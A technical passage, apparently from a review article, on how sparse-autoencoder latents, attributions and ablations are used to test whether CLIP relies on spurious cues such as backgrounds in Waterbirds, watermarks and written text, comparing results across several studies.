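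These scores can favour the wrong latent when the attribute and the label are correlated. In the invented data from the first section, 450 of the 500 watermarked pictures show cartons, but only 50 of the 500 without a watermark do. Suppose one latent has activation 1 on every carton and 0 on every mailbox, with or without a watermark. Its average activation is 0.9 on watermarked pictures and 0.1 on the others, a difference of 0.8. A true watermark latent, with activation 1 on 70% of the watermarked pictures and 0 on all other pictures, scores only 0.7. Correlation ranks the two latents in the same order, at 0.80 and 0.73. Ablating the carton latent would remove what the classifier needs to recognise cartons. Comparing pictures within one class avoids this mistake, because among cartons the carton latent scores 0 and the watermark latent still scores 0.7.

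None of these scores depends on the classifier, either. Replacing the class names "carton" and "mailbox" with "cat" and "dog" leaves every latent's $\Delta_j$ unchanged but changes the effect of ablating it.

### Attribution

Dreyer and colleagues rank latents by effect instead. They work on the class token after the last transformer layer, where only a normalisation step (LayerNorm) and a linear projection remain before the image embedding $u$. The output they explain is the cosine similarity $y$ between $u$ and a text embedding $t$. The attribution of latent $j$ is the amount by which $y$ would fall if the latent's activation were zero:

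$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

The approximation treats $y$ as linear in $a_j$. The gradient gives the slope at the actual activation, and $a_j$ is the distance to zero. One backward pass gives the slopes for all latents.

They compare this with the Logit Lens, an older and simpler score that interpretability researchers first used on language models. It takes the latent's direction, passes it through the normalisation and projection as if nothing else were in the picture, and measures its similarity to the text. If $w_j$ is the direction after those two steps, then

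$$\text{LogitLens}_j(t) = \frac{w_j \cdot t}{\|w_j\|\,\|t\|}.$$

This number is the same for every picture, including pictures where the latent is inactive. Dreyer and colleagues show how it relates to the gradient. Provided that the constant LayerNorm adds is small,

$$a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = m_j\left(\text{LogitLens}_j(t) - y\,\frac{w_j\cdot u}{\|w_j\|\,\|u\|}\right), \qquad m_j = a_j\,\frac{\|w_j\|}{\|u\|}\,\frac{\|v_j-\mu_{v_j}\|}{\|h-\mu_h\|}.$$

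Here $\mu$ is the average of a vector's coordinates, which LayerNorm subtracts. The latent's magnitude $m_j$ is the size of its contribution relative to the whole embedding, and it is zero when the latent is inactive. The second term in the brackets corrects for overlap between $w_j$ and $u$. Adding more of $w_j$ brings the embedding closer to the text if $w_j$ points towards $t$, but it also makes the embedding longer if $w_j$ points the same way as $u$. Cosine similarity divides by that length, so a latent that mostly repeats what is already in the embedding gets less credit.

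The correction can change the sign. Suppose that an invented embedding $u = (4, 3)$ has only two components and that the text direction is $(1, 0)$, which makes the similarity 0.8. Leaving out LayerNorm, the scores are:

| | Object latent | Background latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activation | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Logit Lens | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Activation × Logit Lens | 1.75 | 2.25 |
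| Activation × gradient | 0.126 | −0.126 |
| Exact attribution | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The background latent ranks first both by activation and by activation times Logit Lens, but ablating it raises the similarity from 0.8 to 1.0. The gradient has the correct sign for both latents but underestimates both effects by more than a third, because $y$ is curved. CLIP's similarities between a picture and its class name are far lower than 0.8, so the correction for curvature is smaller in practice.

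The two gradient attributions in the table add up to zero. Lengthening an embedding doesn't change its cosine similarity to anything, so the gradient attributions of all its parts must cancel. Those parts include the autoencoder's constant $b$ and the reconstruction error, which are two extra components in the derivation and stay in place. The attribution therefore estimates the effect of an error-preserving ablation.

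For a zero-shot prediction, the difference between a latent's attributions for two classes is the more relevant quantity. The correction term in that difference is multiplied by $y_A - y_B$, the gap between the two class scores, so it almost disappears when the classes are nearly tied. Activation times the difference in Logit Lens scores should therefore be almost as good as the gradient on borderline pictures, where an ablation is most likely to change the prediction.

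Exact ablation would also be practical here, since each picture has at most 64 active latents and very little of the network is left to run. The gradient saves much more computation in earlier layers, where each exact ablation means rerunning attention, but Dreyer and colleagues tested the gradient only on the last layer.

### Deleting and inserting latents

Dreyer and colleagues used two tests to check whether a ranking finds the latents that matter. Both used 50 test pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the similarity between a picture and its own class name as the output. The deletion test set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero one after another and recorded the similarity at each step. A good ranking makes the similarity fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test started with all latents at zero and restored them in ranked order, so a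 larger area is better.

The deletion test has two versions. The local version ranks the latents separately for each picture. The global version averages the scores over a class's 50 pictures and deletes the same latents from all of them. Because the latents are chosen and tested on the same pictures, the global version doesn't show how well a ranking carries over to new ones.

The comparison covered six rankings:

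- activation × gradient,
- activation × Logit Lens,
- Logit Lens alone,
- "energy", which here is just the latent's activation, because all directions have length 1,
- Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps (here ten) between zero and the actual activation,
- a random order of the latents active on the picture.

In the two deletion tests on the large model, ViT-L/14, random order gave areas of 25.7 and 25.3, which appear to be average similarities in per cent. Ranking by activation reduced them to 21.5 and 19.2, the Logit Lens to 20.0 in both tests, and Integrated Gradients to 16.9 and 17.7. Activation is still useful, since it achieved 48% of Integrated Gradients' reduction from random order in one test and 81% in the other. The standard errors are about 0.01, so sampling noise can't explain these differences.

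Dreyer and colleagues report that activation times gradient did best overall, with the largest drops in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion. Activation times Logit Lens came close in deletion but often did worse in insertion. They suggest that interactions between latents matter more when few latents are present, and that the correction term partly captures these interactions. Integrated Gradients generally did best once many latents had been removed, but it takes about ten times as much compute as a single gradient.

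On the two largest models, ranking by activation gave an odd result at the first step. Dreyer and colleagues think this indicates that some of the most active latents add nothing to the output or even counteract it, like the background latent in the table. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from the shape of a curve and they didn't follow up on individual latents.

Averaging the scores over 500 random pictures instead of pictures of the class made every ranking that depends on the pictures much worse, and the Logit Lens, which doesn't use them, came out best. This makes sense, because 500 random pictures from 1,000 classes contain an average of only 0.5 pictures per class. A search for spurious latents could fail in the same way. If only one picture in a hundred has a watermark, the watermark latent's average attribution will be tiny, even if it determines the prediction on that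 one picture.

### From attributions to a shortlist

A high attribution doesn't make a latent spurious. The latents with the highest attributions for "carton" should mostly be ones for cardboard and boxes, so a search for shortcuts needs a second criterion.

Dreyer and colleagues propose two. One keeps latents that have a high attribution but whose top pictures fit the expected class names badly. The other looks for latents that matter more on a picture than they normally do for the class. For each class, they compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of a latent's attribution over about 200 training pictures. They then take pictures of other things that nevertheless score high for the class, and flag the latent if

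$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

and it has at least ten nonzero activations. This is how they found their more than 220 failure cases, after looking through the flagged latents by hand.

The hand check is necessary because the $z$-score assumes roughly normal attributions, but a sparse latent's attributions are mostly zero. Suppose a latent is active on two of the 200 class pictures, with the same attribution $r$ each time. The mean is $0.01r$ and the standard deviation is about $0.1r$, so any new picture with attribution $r$ gets a $z$-score of about 10, however small $r$ is. A high $z$-score therefore doesn't mean a large effect. The rule tends to select latents that are rare for the class, which is reasonable when looking for unexpected features.

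Researchers at OpenAI used a more direct contrast in a language model that sometimes gave misaligned answers. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions of the same prompts, picked the 100 latents whose attributions differed most between the two, and then separately measured each latent's causal link to misaligned behaviour. For CLIP, one could compare attributions on watermarked mailboxes that the classifier misclassifies with those on mailboxes it classifies correctly. One would still need to measure each latent's causal effect separately, since an attribution is only an estimate of it.

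### Why recorded activations don't settle the effect

One might hope to avoid gradients by recording what the classifier outputs as well, and ranking latents by how well their activations predict that output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that even this is not enough in general. Its simplest example is an activation with two coordinates that are equal on every input, and an output that depends only on the second:

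$$x_1 = x_2 \ \text{on all inputs}, \qquad F(x) = x_2.$$

A regression of the output on $x_1$ has slope 1, which implies that raising $x_1$ by 1 would raise the output by 1. In fact nothing would happen. Nor could more data of the same kind reveal the mistake, as a second line shows:

$$G_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

For any $t$, $G_t$ gives the same output as $F$ on every input that occurs, but raising $x_1$ by 1 changes the output of $G_t$ by $t$. The records would therefore be identical whether the effect was 0, 1 or −50. For example, if every duck in a collection of photographs is on water, we can't tell from recorded activations and scores whether the classifier responds to the duck or to the water.

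The proof extends this to any score computed from recorded activations and outputs, including correlations, differences between class means, rank tests and probe weights. It applies whenever the average edit points in a direction along which the recorded activations never vary. This is often the case, because the differences between $n$ recorded activations span at most $n-1$ dimensions. For CLIP, whether the condition holds depends on where the edit is made. The class token of a base-sized model has 768 coordinates, and its activations will probably vary in every direction across a few thousand varied pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the 50 tokens together have 38,400 coordinates, and many test sets have fewer pictures than that.

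Where the condition doesn't hold, a probe can still be badly wrong. For a linear probe, the paper splits the gap between the change the probe implies, $\rho$, and the first-order effect of the edit, $\alpha$, into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The term $s$ arises when the output is a curved function of the activation, so the slope across inputs differs from the local slope at each one. The term $c$ is omitted-variable bias, in which the probe attributes to a latent the effects of whatever varies with it. In the two-coordinate example, $c$ accounts for the whole gap. The term $e$ matters for ablation because ablating a latent makes a bigger change where the latent is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive on those inputs.

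The experiments used four language models, each with an autoencoder at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. All edits kept the reconstruction error. For single-latent ablations that had any effect, the table gives the percentage of cases in which each method predicted its direction correctly:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 |
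| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 |

The probe does worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It reads only the last token, and many of the selected latents are never active there, so it predicts no change for them. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the latents that had a non-negligible gradient estimate. On Llama this was true of only 4%, and the probe still got just 35% of the signs right, but that result comes from very few latents. A probe that reads all positions would probably do better, but in the paper, probes on position-averaged activations still overstated the effects overall.

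The difference also changed which latents ranked highest. The gradient ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with three for a more elaborate statistical test of importance and one for the probe weight. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

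Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly and were still mostly accurate when the step was as large as the latent's highest recorded activation. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents, so the effects of strong steering need to be tested directly.

None of these experiments used CLIP, so the percentages may not carry over. But the mathematical result is not specific to language models, and it covers several selection rules that researchers use on CLIP: a threshold on the difference in mean activation between pictures with and without water, the weights of a probe trained to detect water, and the activation threshold that led Dreyer and colleagues to the watermark latent. The result doesn't cover activation times gradient or the Logit Lens, because both use the classifier's own weights. It also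 doesn't cover a linear probe that is itself the classifier under test, because the exact effect of an ablation can then be calculated from the probe's weights.

### Latents that point the right way but stay inactive

Another way to find a water latent is to look for the one whose direction is most similar to a known water direction, such as the weights of a water probe. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows how this can fail in a toy model that represents 32 features in eight dimensions, 22 of them well. In a well-trained autoencoder, each of the 22 had a latent with a closely matching direction. For two of them, the cosine similarity between latent and feature was above 0.999 in absolute value, but the latent was inactive on all 500 test inputs that contained the feature, so ablating it had no effect.

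This happens because the toy model saves space by storing some pairs of features on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions. The autoencoder learns one latent for the axis, but a latent's activation can't be negative, so it responds to one feature of the pair and stays at zero for the other. The usual matching method ignores the sign and counts both features as found. Better training doesn't help because it only makes the match more exact. Steering with the latent's direction reversed can still work. It raised the two missing features' outputs 203 and 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs.

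A deliberately poor autoencoder did much worse in the first run, where 17 of 22 matched latents stayed inactive. This 77% is a share of all matched pairs, although the abstract describes the inactive latents as having passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a repeat with fixed computing settings, three of the 18 latents that passed were inactive. In a small check on GPT-2, one of the seven latents that passed a lower threshold was inactive, and a single latent was the closest match for eight of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

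Ranking by the Logit Lens alone carries the same risk, because it also uses only a direction. Activation times gradient avoids this risk, since an inactive latent has an attribution of zero. Checking that the latent is active on pictures with the attribute takes little effort and would have caught all of these cases. If CLIP stored land and water as opposite ends of one axis, a single latent might represent both, active on water and zero on land. Ablating it on pictures of land would then change nothing, even if the classifier relied on the background. We can't infer whether CLIP does this from a toy model trained with a single random seed.

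### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Han and colleagues study which parts of an image activate a latent, rather than whether the latent affects the output. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), starts from a latent's activation at one patch in CLIP, traces it back through the attention layers to the input, and scores each input patch by how much it contributed.

They tested the scores with another insertion test, this time on the image. Starting from a blank image, they pasted in the original patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. Across the layers they tested, it recovered faster when patches were ordered by their CaFE scores than when they were ordered by how active the latent was on each patch. Even latents that are active in the expected place showed a modest gain. The "despair" latent depended on both spilled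 pills and a frowning face, and a "roaring face" latent depended on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

Such displaced latents were rare in the first eight layers, where all of them were active on the class token. They became common in later layers, where they often represented abstract or composite ideas such as "knight in armour" or "three".

A researcher may shortlist a "water latent" because it is active on water. If a bird's webbed feet cause that activation, ablating the latent removes information about the bird, and a change in the prediction would look like reliance on the background. The researcher can catch this mistake before any ablation by blanking out the water and checking whether the latent's activation falls, wherever in the image it peaks.

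## Backgrounds: the Waterbirds experiments

The water latent described so far is invented. Joseph and colleagues looked for real background latents in CLIP and switched them off to test whether CLIP's zero-shot predictions depend on the scenery behind a bird. Their test images come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019.

### Birds on the wrong background

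Each Waterbirds picture shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto another, which shows either water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as ducks, from landbirds, such as sparrows. The background matches the type of bird in nearly all the training pictures, but it is spurious because a duck pasted onto a forest is still a duck. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, count only 240 mismatched pictures among the 4,795 in the training set. In the test set, half of the 5,794 pictures are mismatched: 642 waterbirds on land and 2,255 landbirds on water.

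CLIP was not trained on this set, so if it relies on the background, it presumably learned to do so from web pictures, where ducks mostly appear on water.

The group with the lowest accuracy varies between models. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives the accuracy of four CLIP vision transformers on each group. One correctly classified 88.5% of landbirds on land but only 34.6% of landbirds on water. Another was least accurate on waterbirds on land, at 41.3%, and reached only 68.9% on waterbirds on water, so it tends to classify birds as landbirds whatever the background.

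Worst-group accuracy depends both on how much CLIP relies on the background and on how much it favours one class overall. An edit that makes CLIP more likely to answer "waterbird" for every picture will raise accuracy on waterbirds on land, even if CLIP relies on the background as much as before. Comparing accuracy across all four groups can usually separate the two effects. If CLIP relies less on the background, accuracy should improve for both mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If the edit only shifts answers towards "waterbird", accuracy rises for both waterbird groups and falls for both landbird groups.

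### Ablating background latents layer by layer

Joseph and colleagues worked with CLIP ViT-B/32, the base-sized model with 32-pixel patches. They also applied their four-step procedure to hair colour in pictures of faces and, in modified form, to written text.

1. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each of the 12 layers. For Waterbirds they compared three kinds: one with an L1 penalty and one top-k, both trained on ImageNet, and a top-k autoencoder trained on Waterbirds itself.
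2. They split the training pictures by background and selected the latents whose average activation over water exceeded that over land by more than a threshold.
3. They zero-ablated the selected latents on validation pictures, one layer at a time, with thresholds from 0.000001 to 1. For each layer they kept two thresholds. The strict one did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed one put the worst group first and let the other groups lose up to 4% accuracy.
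4. They repeated the chosen ablations on the test pictures. As controls, they ablated random latents, and they ran the same search on CLIP's ordinary neurons, meaning the single coordinates of its activations.

The selection rule has the same weakness as in the carton example. Most training pictures with water show waterbirds, so duck latents can pass too. The validation step helps, because ablating duck latents makes CLIP worse at recognising ducks. But this step may then reject a whole set of latents that includes the right background ones.

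It is also unclear why ablating water latents should help classify waterbirds on land, since a latent that responds only to water would already be inactive in those images. Joseph and colleagues show example latents for both land and water, so perhaps they applied the rule in both directions. If they did not, the selected latents must respond to more than water.

### What the ablations changed

Before any edit, the model classified 68.81% of the test pictures correctly but only 22.43% of its worst group, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The best strict result came from layer 2 (layers are numbered 0 to 11), where worst-group accuracy rose to 24.61%. The best relaxed result was 36.6%, from layer 5.

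Joseph and colleagues don't give counts, but all three percentages fit a group of 642 pictures, almost certainly the waterbirds on land. That would mean CLIP classified about 144 of them correctly before the edit, 158 after the strict ablation and 235 after the relaxed one. Over the whole test set, the relaxed ablation raised the number of correct pictures by an estimated 73. Since this worst group gained 91, the other three groups together lost about 18. That loss is small compared with the gain, but without separate figures for those groups we can't tell whether CLIP relied less on the background or just answered "waterbird" more often.

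The experiments covered 36 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder and 12 layers. Under the strict rule, worst-group accuracy rose in five combinations and fell in two. In the other 29, neither worst-group nor overall accuracy changed. Those 29 include every combination with an autoencoder trained on Waterbirds.

I would be wrong to count these as 29 measurements of no effect.

The search keeps whichever threshold does best on the validation images, and the highest thresholds may select no latents. In many layers, the search ablated nothing, probably because every set that changed the results made them worse. A drop in accuracy after removing a set would also show that predictions depend on those latents, but the search discards such sets.

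Worst-group accuracy changed more under the relaxed rule, rising in 16 combinations, falling in six and staying the same in 14. Some edits chosen to help the worst group lowered its accuracy on the test pictures. With a Waterbirds-trained autoencoder at layer 1, for example, it fell to 19.16%.

The search on ordinary neurons changed nothing at any layer under either rule. Joseph and colleagues attribute the difference to the autoencoder's finer representation of the background, which is plausible because a single neuron usually responds to several properties. But zeroing even one coordinate on every picture would probably change at least one of the 5,794 predictions, so here too the search most likely found no helpful set and left CLIP unedited. This is weaker evidence than an ablation that had no effect.

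### The best of 36 results

The main results table combines figures from different autoencoders, which makes the edits look better than any single one was. For layer 2, it lists 71.95% overall accuracy and 24.61% worst-group accuracy. The L1 autoencoder reached 24.61% for the worst group but only 68.99% overall, while the top-k autoencoder reached 71.95% overall but lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

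Joseph and colleagues set the thresholds on validation images but chose the best layer and autoencoder using the test results. The highest of 36 noisy results is usually partly due to luck. A net gain of 14 images would be convincing if it came from 14 corrections and no new mistakes, but not if it came from 60 corrections and 46 new mistakes.

The relaxed gain of 91 pictures is too large to explain this way, and results at nearby layers support it. With L1 autoencoders, worst-group accuracy reached 33.96% at layer 3 and 33.18% at layer 6. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in earlier layers, before they mix with other features. The L1 results fit this fairly well, but the top-k autoencoders did best at layer 1 and the Waterbirds-trained ones at layer 6, so the best layer depends on the autoencoder as well as on CLIP.

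### What the random controls reveal about the error

Random latents are usually inactive, so ablating them usually has little effect. The nearly unchanged control results are therefore better evidence about how the ablations treated the reconstruction error than about the background latents. The paper's formula for the autoencoder includes an error term, but the paper does not specify whether the ablations keep it. They very probably did, because most random runs gave exactly 68.81% and 22.43% even though the top-k autoencoders explained only 68% to 83% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer.

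One control is hard to explain. With the top-k autoencoder at layer 2, ablating random latents cut overall accuracy to 64.2%, a loss of about 267 pictures. Omitting the reconstruction error is an unlikely cause. This autoencoder explained the least variance, but those at layers 3 and 5 explained barely more, and ablating random latents in them hardly changed accuracy. Perhaps the random set included a latent that is active on almost every picture. The tables give only one figure per control, so how much the controls normally vary is unknown. Ablating chosen latents in the same autoencoder produced the largest overall gain, about three points, but this is less impressive when ablating random ones can change accuracy by almost five.

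### Ablating attention heads

Researchers had already tried a coarser edit on Waterbirds, which was to remove whole attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, 12 in the base model and 16 in the large one. Each head adds its own vector to the class token, so the image embedding is a sum of the heads' contributions and some other terms. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to remove the heads associated with places.

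To find out what an attention head does, Gandelsman and colleagues took 3,498 short descriptions and chose those whose text embeddings accounted for most of the variation in the head's output. For one head, the top descriptions included "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada". They labelled such heads as location heads by hand, then replaced each one's contribution to the image embedding with its average.

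In the large model, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. The control was the best of five trials, each ablating ten random heads. It reached 57.7%, so a lucky random choice can produce ten points of the 25-point gain. This control is much more demanding than ablating random latents, because every head contributes something on every picture.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, replaced hand labelling with a score that measures how closely a component's contribution follows the whole embedding along the directions of place words such as "beach", "forest" and "marsh". They mean-ablated the ten components that were most specific to location and not to birds. They also rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds.

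Both studies report all four groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ablation.

| Group | Gandelsman and colleagues, large model | Balasubramanian and colleagues, base model |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 → 92.1 | 92.0 → 81.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 → 77.8 | 50.7 → 74.6 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 → 72.9 | 53.4 → 74.4 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 → 94.9 | 94.8 → 85.7 |

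Both mismatched groups improved in both studies, as expected if CLIP relies less on the background. A general shift towards one class would not improve both. The large model lost almost no accuracy on the matched groups, but the base model lost about ten points on each. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, the edit to the base model raises average accuracy only when fewer than about 70% of the birds are on their usual background. It would probably lower accuracy on ordinary photographs of ducks.

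### Heads that link the background to the bird

Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, finds the attention head with the largest contribution on each mismatched picture, then compares the pictures CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Heads that dominate more often when CLIP is wrong are suspected of responding to the background, while the others presumably respond to the bird itself.

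The method mean-ablates the suspect heads. It also strengthens the bird heads along text directions for visual differences between the two kinds of bird, which the language model GPT-4o listed. With both changes, worst-group accuracy reached 71% to 75% in three sizes of CLIP. Most of the gain came from the strengthening. In the large model, ablation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 51.8%, while strengthening alone raised it to 72.9%. Only the ablation tests whether CLIP relied on the suspect heads. Applying both changes to random heads lowered worst-group accuracy in all three models, to 15.2% in the large one.

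Yeo and colleagues then repeated the search with the background as the classification target, and a different head ranked highest. Ablating the background heads made CLIP much worse at recognising water and land, while ablating the heads from the first search had far less effect. Ablating the heads from the first search also did little harm when CLIP had to name bird and background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". They conclude that these heads encode the association between background and bird, and that other heads encode the background itself.

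If this is right, choosing latents by how active they are over water may pick the wrong ones, and ranking them by their attribution to the difference between the two class scores would better identify those that affect the classification.

The method helped far less on real photographs. In CounterAnimal, a dataset of animals in common and unusual habitats, the three CLIP models were 15 to 21 points less accurate on the unusual ones. Yeo and colleagues ablated the suspect heads they had found on Waterbirds and strengthened the class features, but accuracy on the unusual habitats rose by at most 1.1 points. Either other heads matter in natural scenes, or much of the gap has causes other than the background.

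### Why ablating heads appears to do more

The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent when the researchers only ablated, without strengthening anything.

| Study | Model | Ablated parts | Before | After | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, strict | ViT-B/32 | Latents, layer 2 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Joseph and colleagues, relaxed | ViT-B/32 | Latents, layer 5 | 22.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
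| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Heads | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | Heads | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-H/14 | Heads | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Heads and feed-forward steps | 50.7 | 74.4 | – |
| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Heads | 49.7 | 62.5 | – |
| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | Heads | 44.5 | 51.8 | – |
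| Yeo and colleagues | ViT-H/14 | Heads | 50.3 | 60.5 | – |

The relaxed gain of 14 points is within the range of 6 to 25 points for heads, but the strict gain is much smaller. Even the relaxed result is below the starting point of every head experiment.

Differences between models explain some of this. Gandelsman and colleagues used one method on three models and gained between 6 and 25 points, depending on the model. Starting accuracy also varies between studies. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP on its worst group. An ablation changes a prediction only if its effect exceeds the margin between the two classes. In a model that gets 78% of a group wrong, many of the misclassified images may be too far from the boundary for a small edit to change the prediction.

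However, the ViT-B/32 architecture alone doesn't limit interventions to small effects. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the final embedding of a ViT-B/32 model into 50 concepts and rebuilds it without the background ones. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. The edit also discards whatever the 50 concepts don't capture, so part of the gain could come from the reconstruction rather than the removal of background concepts. Reconstruction alone left average accuracy about the same, but worst-group accuracy could still have changed.

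The rule for choosing latents also matters. With the same model and the same L1 autoencoder at layer 5, the strict rule led to about two more correct classifications in the worst group, and the relaxed rule led to 91 more. The head studies set no comparable limit on losses in other groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues' edit lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water by more than ten points, which would have exceeded even the relaxed limit if the drop was as large on validation pictures.

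Another likely reason is that the background is spread over many latents, so ablating some leaves the others. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that even whole heads share features such as location. A head in the base model can write along 64 independent directions. Mean-ablating the head removes the variation along all of them, for both land and water backgrounds, whereas zeroing a latent removes only one direction, and only in pictures where the latent is active.

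The edits also occur at different points in the network. The head studies change only what each head adds directly to the final embedding, so no later layer can restore what the edit removed. After an ablation at layer 5, six more layers can recover the background from the remaining latents. None of these studies ablated both heads and latents in the same model with the same prompts, which would be the fairest way to separate the explanations.

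### Background gaps in newer encoders

Sarridis and colleagues cover far more models, but they tested them on UrbanCars instead of Waterbirds. UrbanCars pictures vary a second object as well as the background, though the background seems to cause most of the loss in accuracy. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, three CLIP models classified 80% to 84% of the cars correctly when both cues matched. Changing only the second object reduced this to 68% to 75%, and changing only the background reduced it to 33% to 36%.

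Among the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 classified 29.6% of its worst group correctly. A model with the same architecture trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered web dataset, reached 70.4%, so training data evidently matters a great deal. The best model reached 86.4%. When only the size of the image encoder increased, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. The base version of SigLIP 2, a newer family of CLIP-type models from Google, scored 82.4%, while the large version trained on the same data scored 34.4%.

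## Written words, logos and watermarks

Adding text to a picture is much easier than changing its background, so researchers can test whether CLIP relies on text before they intervene on any latent. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues ran this test on photographs of trucks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

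### A logo on every truck

Kauffmann and colleagues started from pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as similar. They used BiLRP, a method that splits the similarity of two embeddings into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each picture. For two photographs of garbage trucks, a small line of text in the lower left corner of both contributed to the similarity in CLIP. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on pictures without captions, the similarity came from the trucks.

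Kauffmann and colleagues tested whether a classifier would inherit this by fitting a linear probe to embeddings from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which is a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer. The probe had to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of trucks and vans, with 50 test pictures each. Inserting a similar logo into all 400 pictures lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, or 18 fewer correct classifications.

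The logo is unlikely to have hurt the CLIP probe merely by covering something useful, because the same logos lowered the scores of probes on the other networks by at most 0.6 points. Also, 43 of the CLIP probe's 78 mistakes (55.1%) were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other networks. One would expect this if the probe had learned from its training pictures that such text goes with garbage trucks.

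The edit shows that the probe relies on something the logo adds, which could be the letters, the sharp edges or the patch of contrast. To narrow down the internal feature responsible, Kauffmann and colleagues also removed the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP. (A feature map is one unit's activations across the whole picture.)

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, with logo |
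|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing one map recovered 3.3 of the 4.5 lost points, and removing ten recovered them all. With 20 removed, accuracy fell equally with and without the logo, a sign of general damage. The result is impressive for such a crude edit, but units this close to the input probably respond to fine strokes, not to words or logos. The paper also describes the classifiers as built on the pruned representations, which suggests that a new probe was trained after each removal. If so, as with the retrained classifier of Bykov and colleagues, the table doesn't quite show what the original probe used.

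The same paper links text to a more worrying error. A probe for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-negative cases from one source. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to written annotations on them. Nobody erased the annotations to see whether the false alarms disappeared, so this evidence is weaker than that from the truck test.

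### When the word names a class

The truck logo misled a probe trained on images with similar logos. Zero-shot classification has a more direct weakness, because the text in a picture can name one of the classes. In a typographic attack, someone writes a word such as "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, and CLIP may classify the photograph as a goose.

Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described such attacks in 2021, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They had found single units in CLIP that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to pictures of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Sharing a unit between a thing and its written name may help explain why CLIP can respond to a label as it would to the thing itself. Such a unit is also a poor target for ablation, since zeroing it to block the word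 would make CLIP worse at recognising real spiders.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This lowered zero-shot accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9% in a base-sized CLIP model and from 85.1% to 61.9% in the largest they tested. Linear probes on the class token identified the written word with over 99% accuracy at the last layer. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half.

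### Ablating text latents

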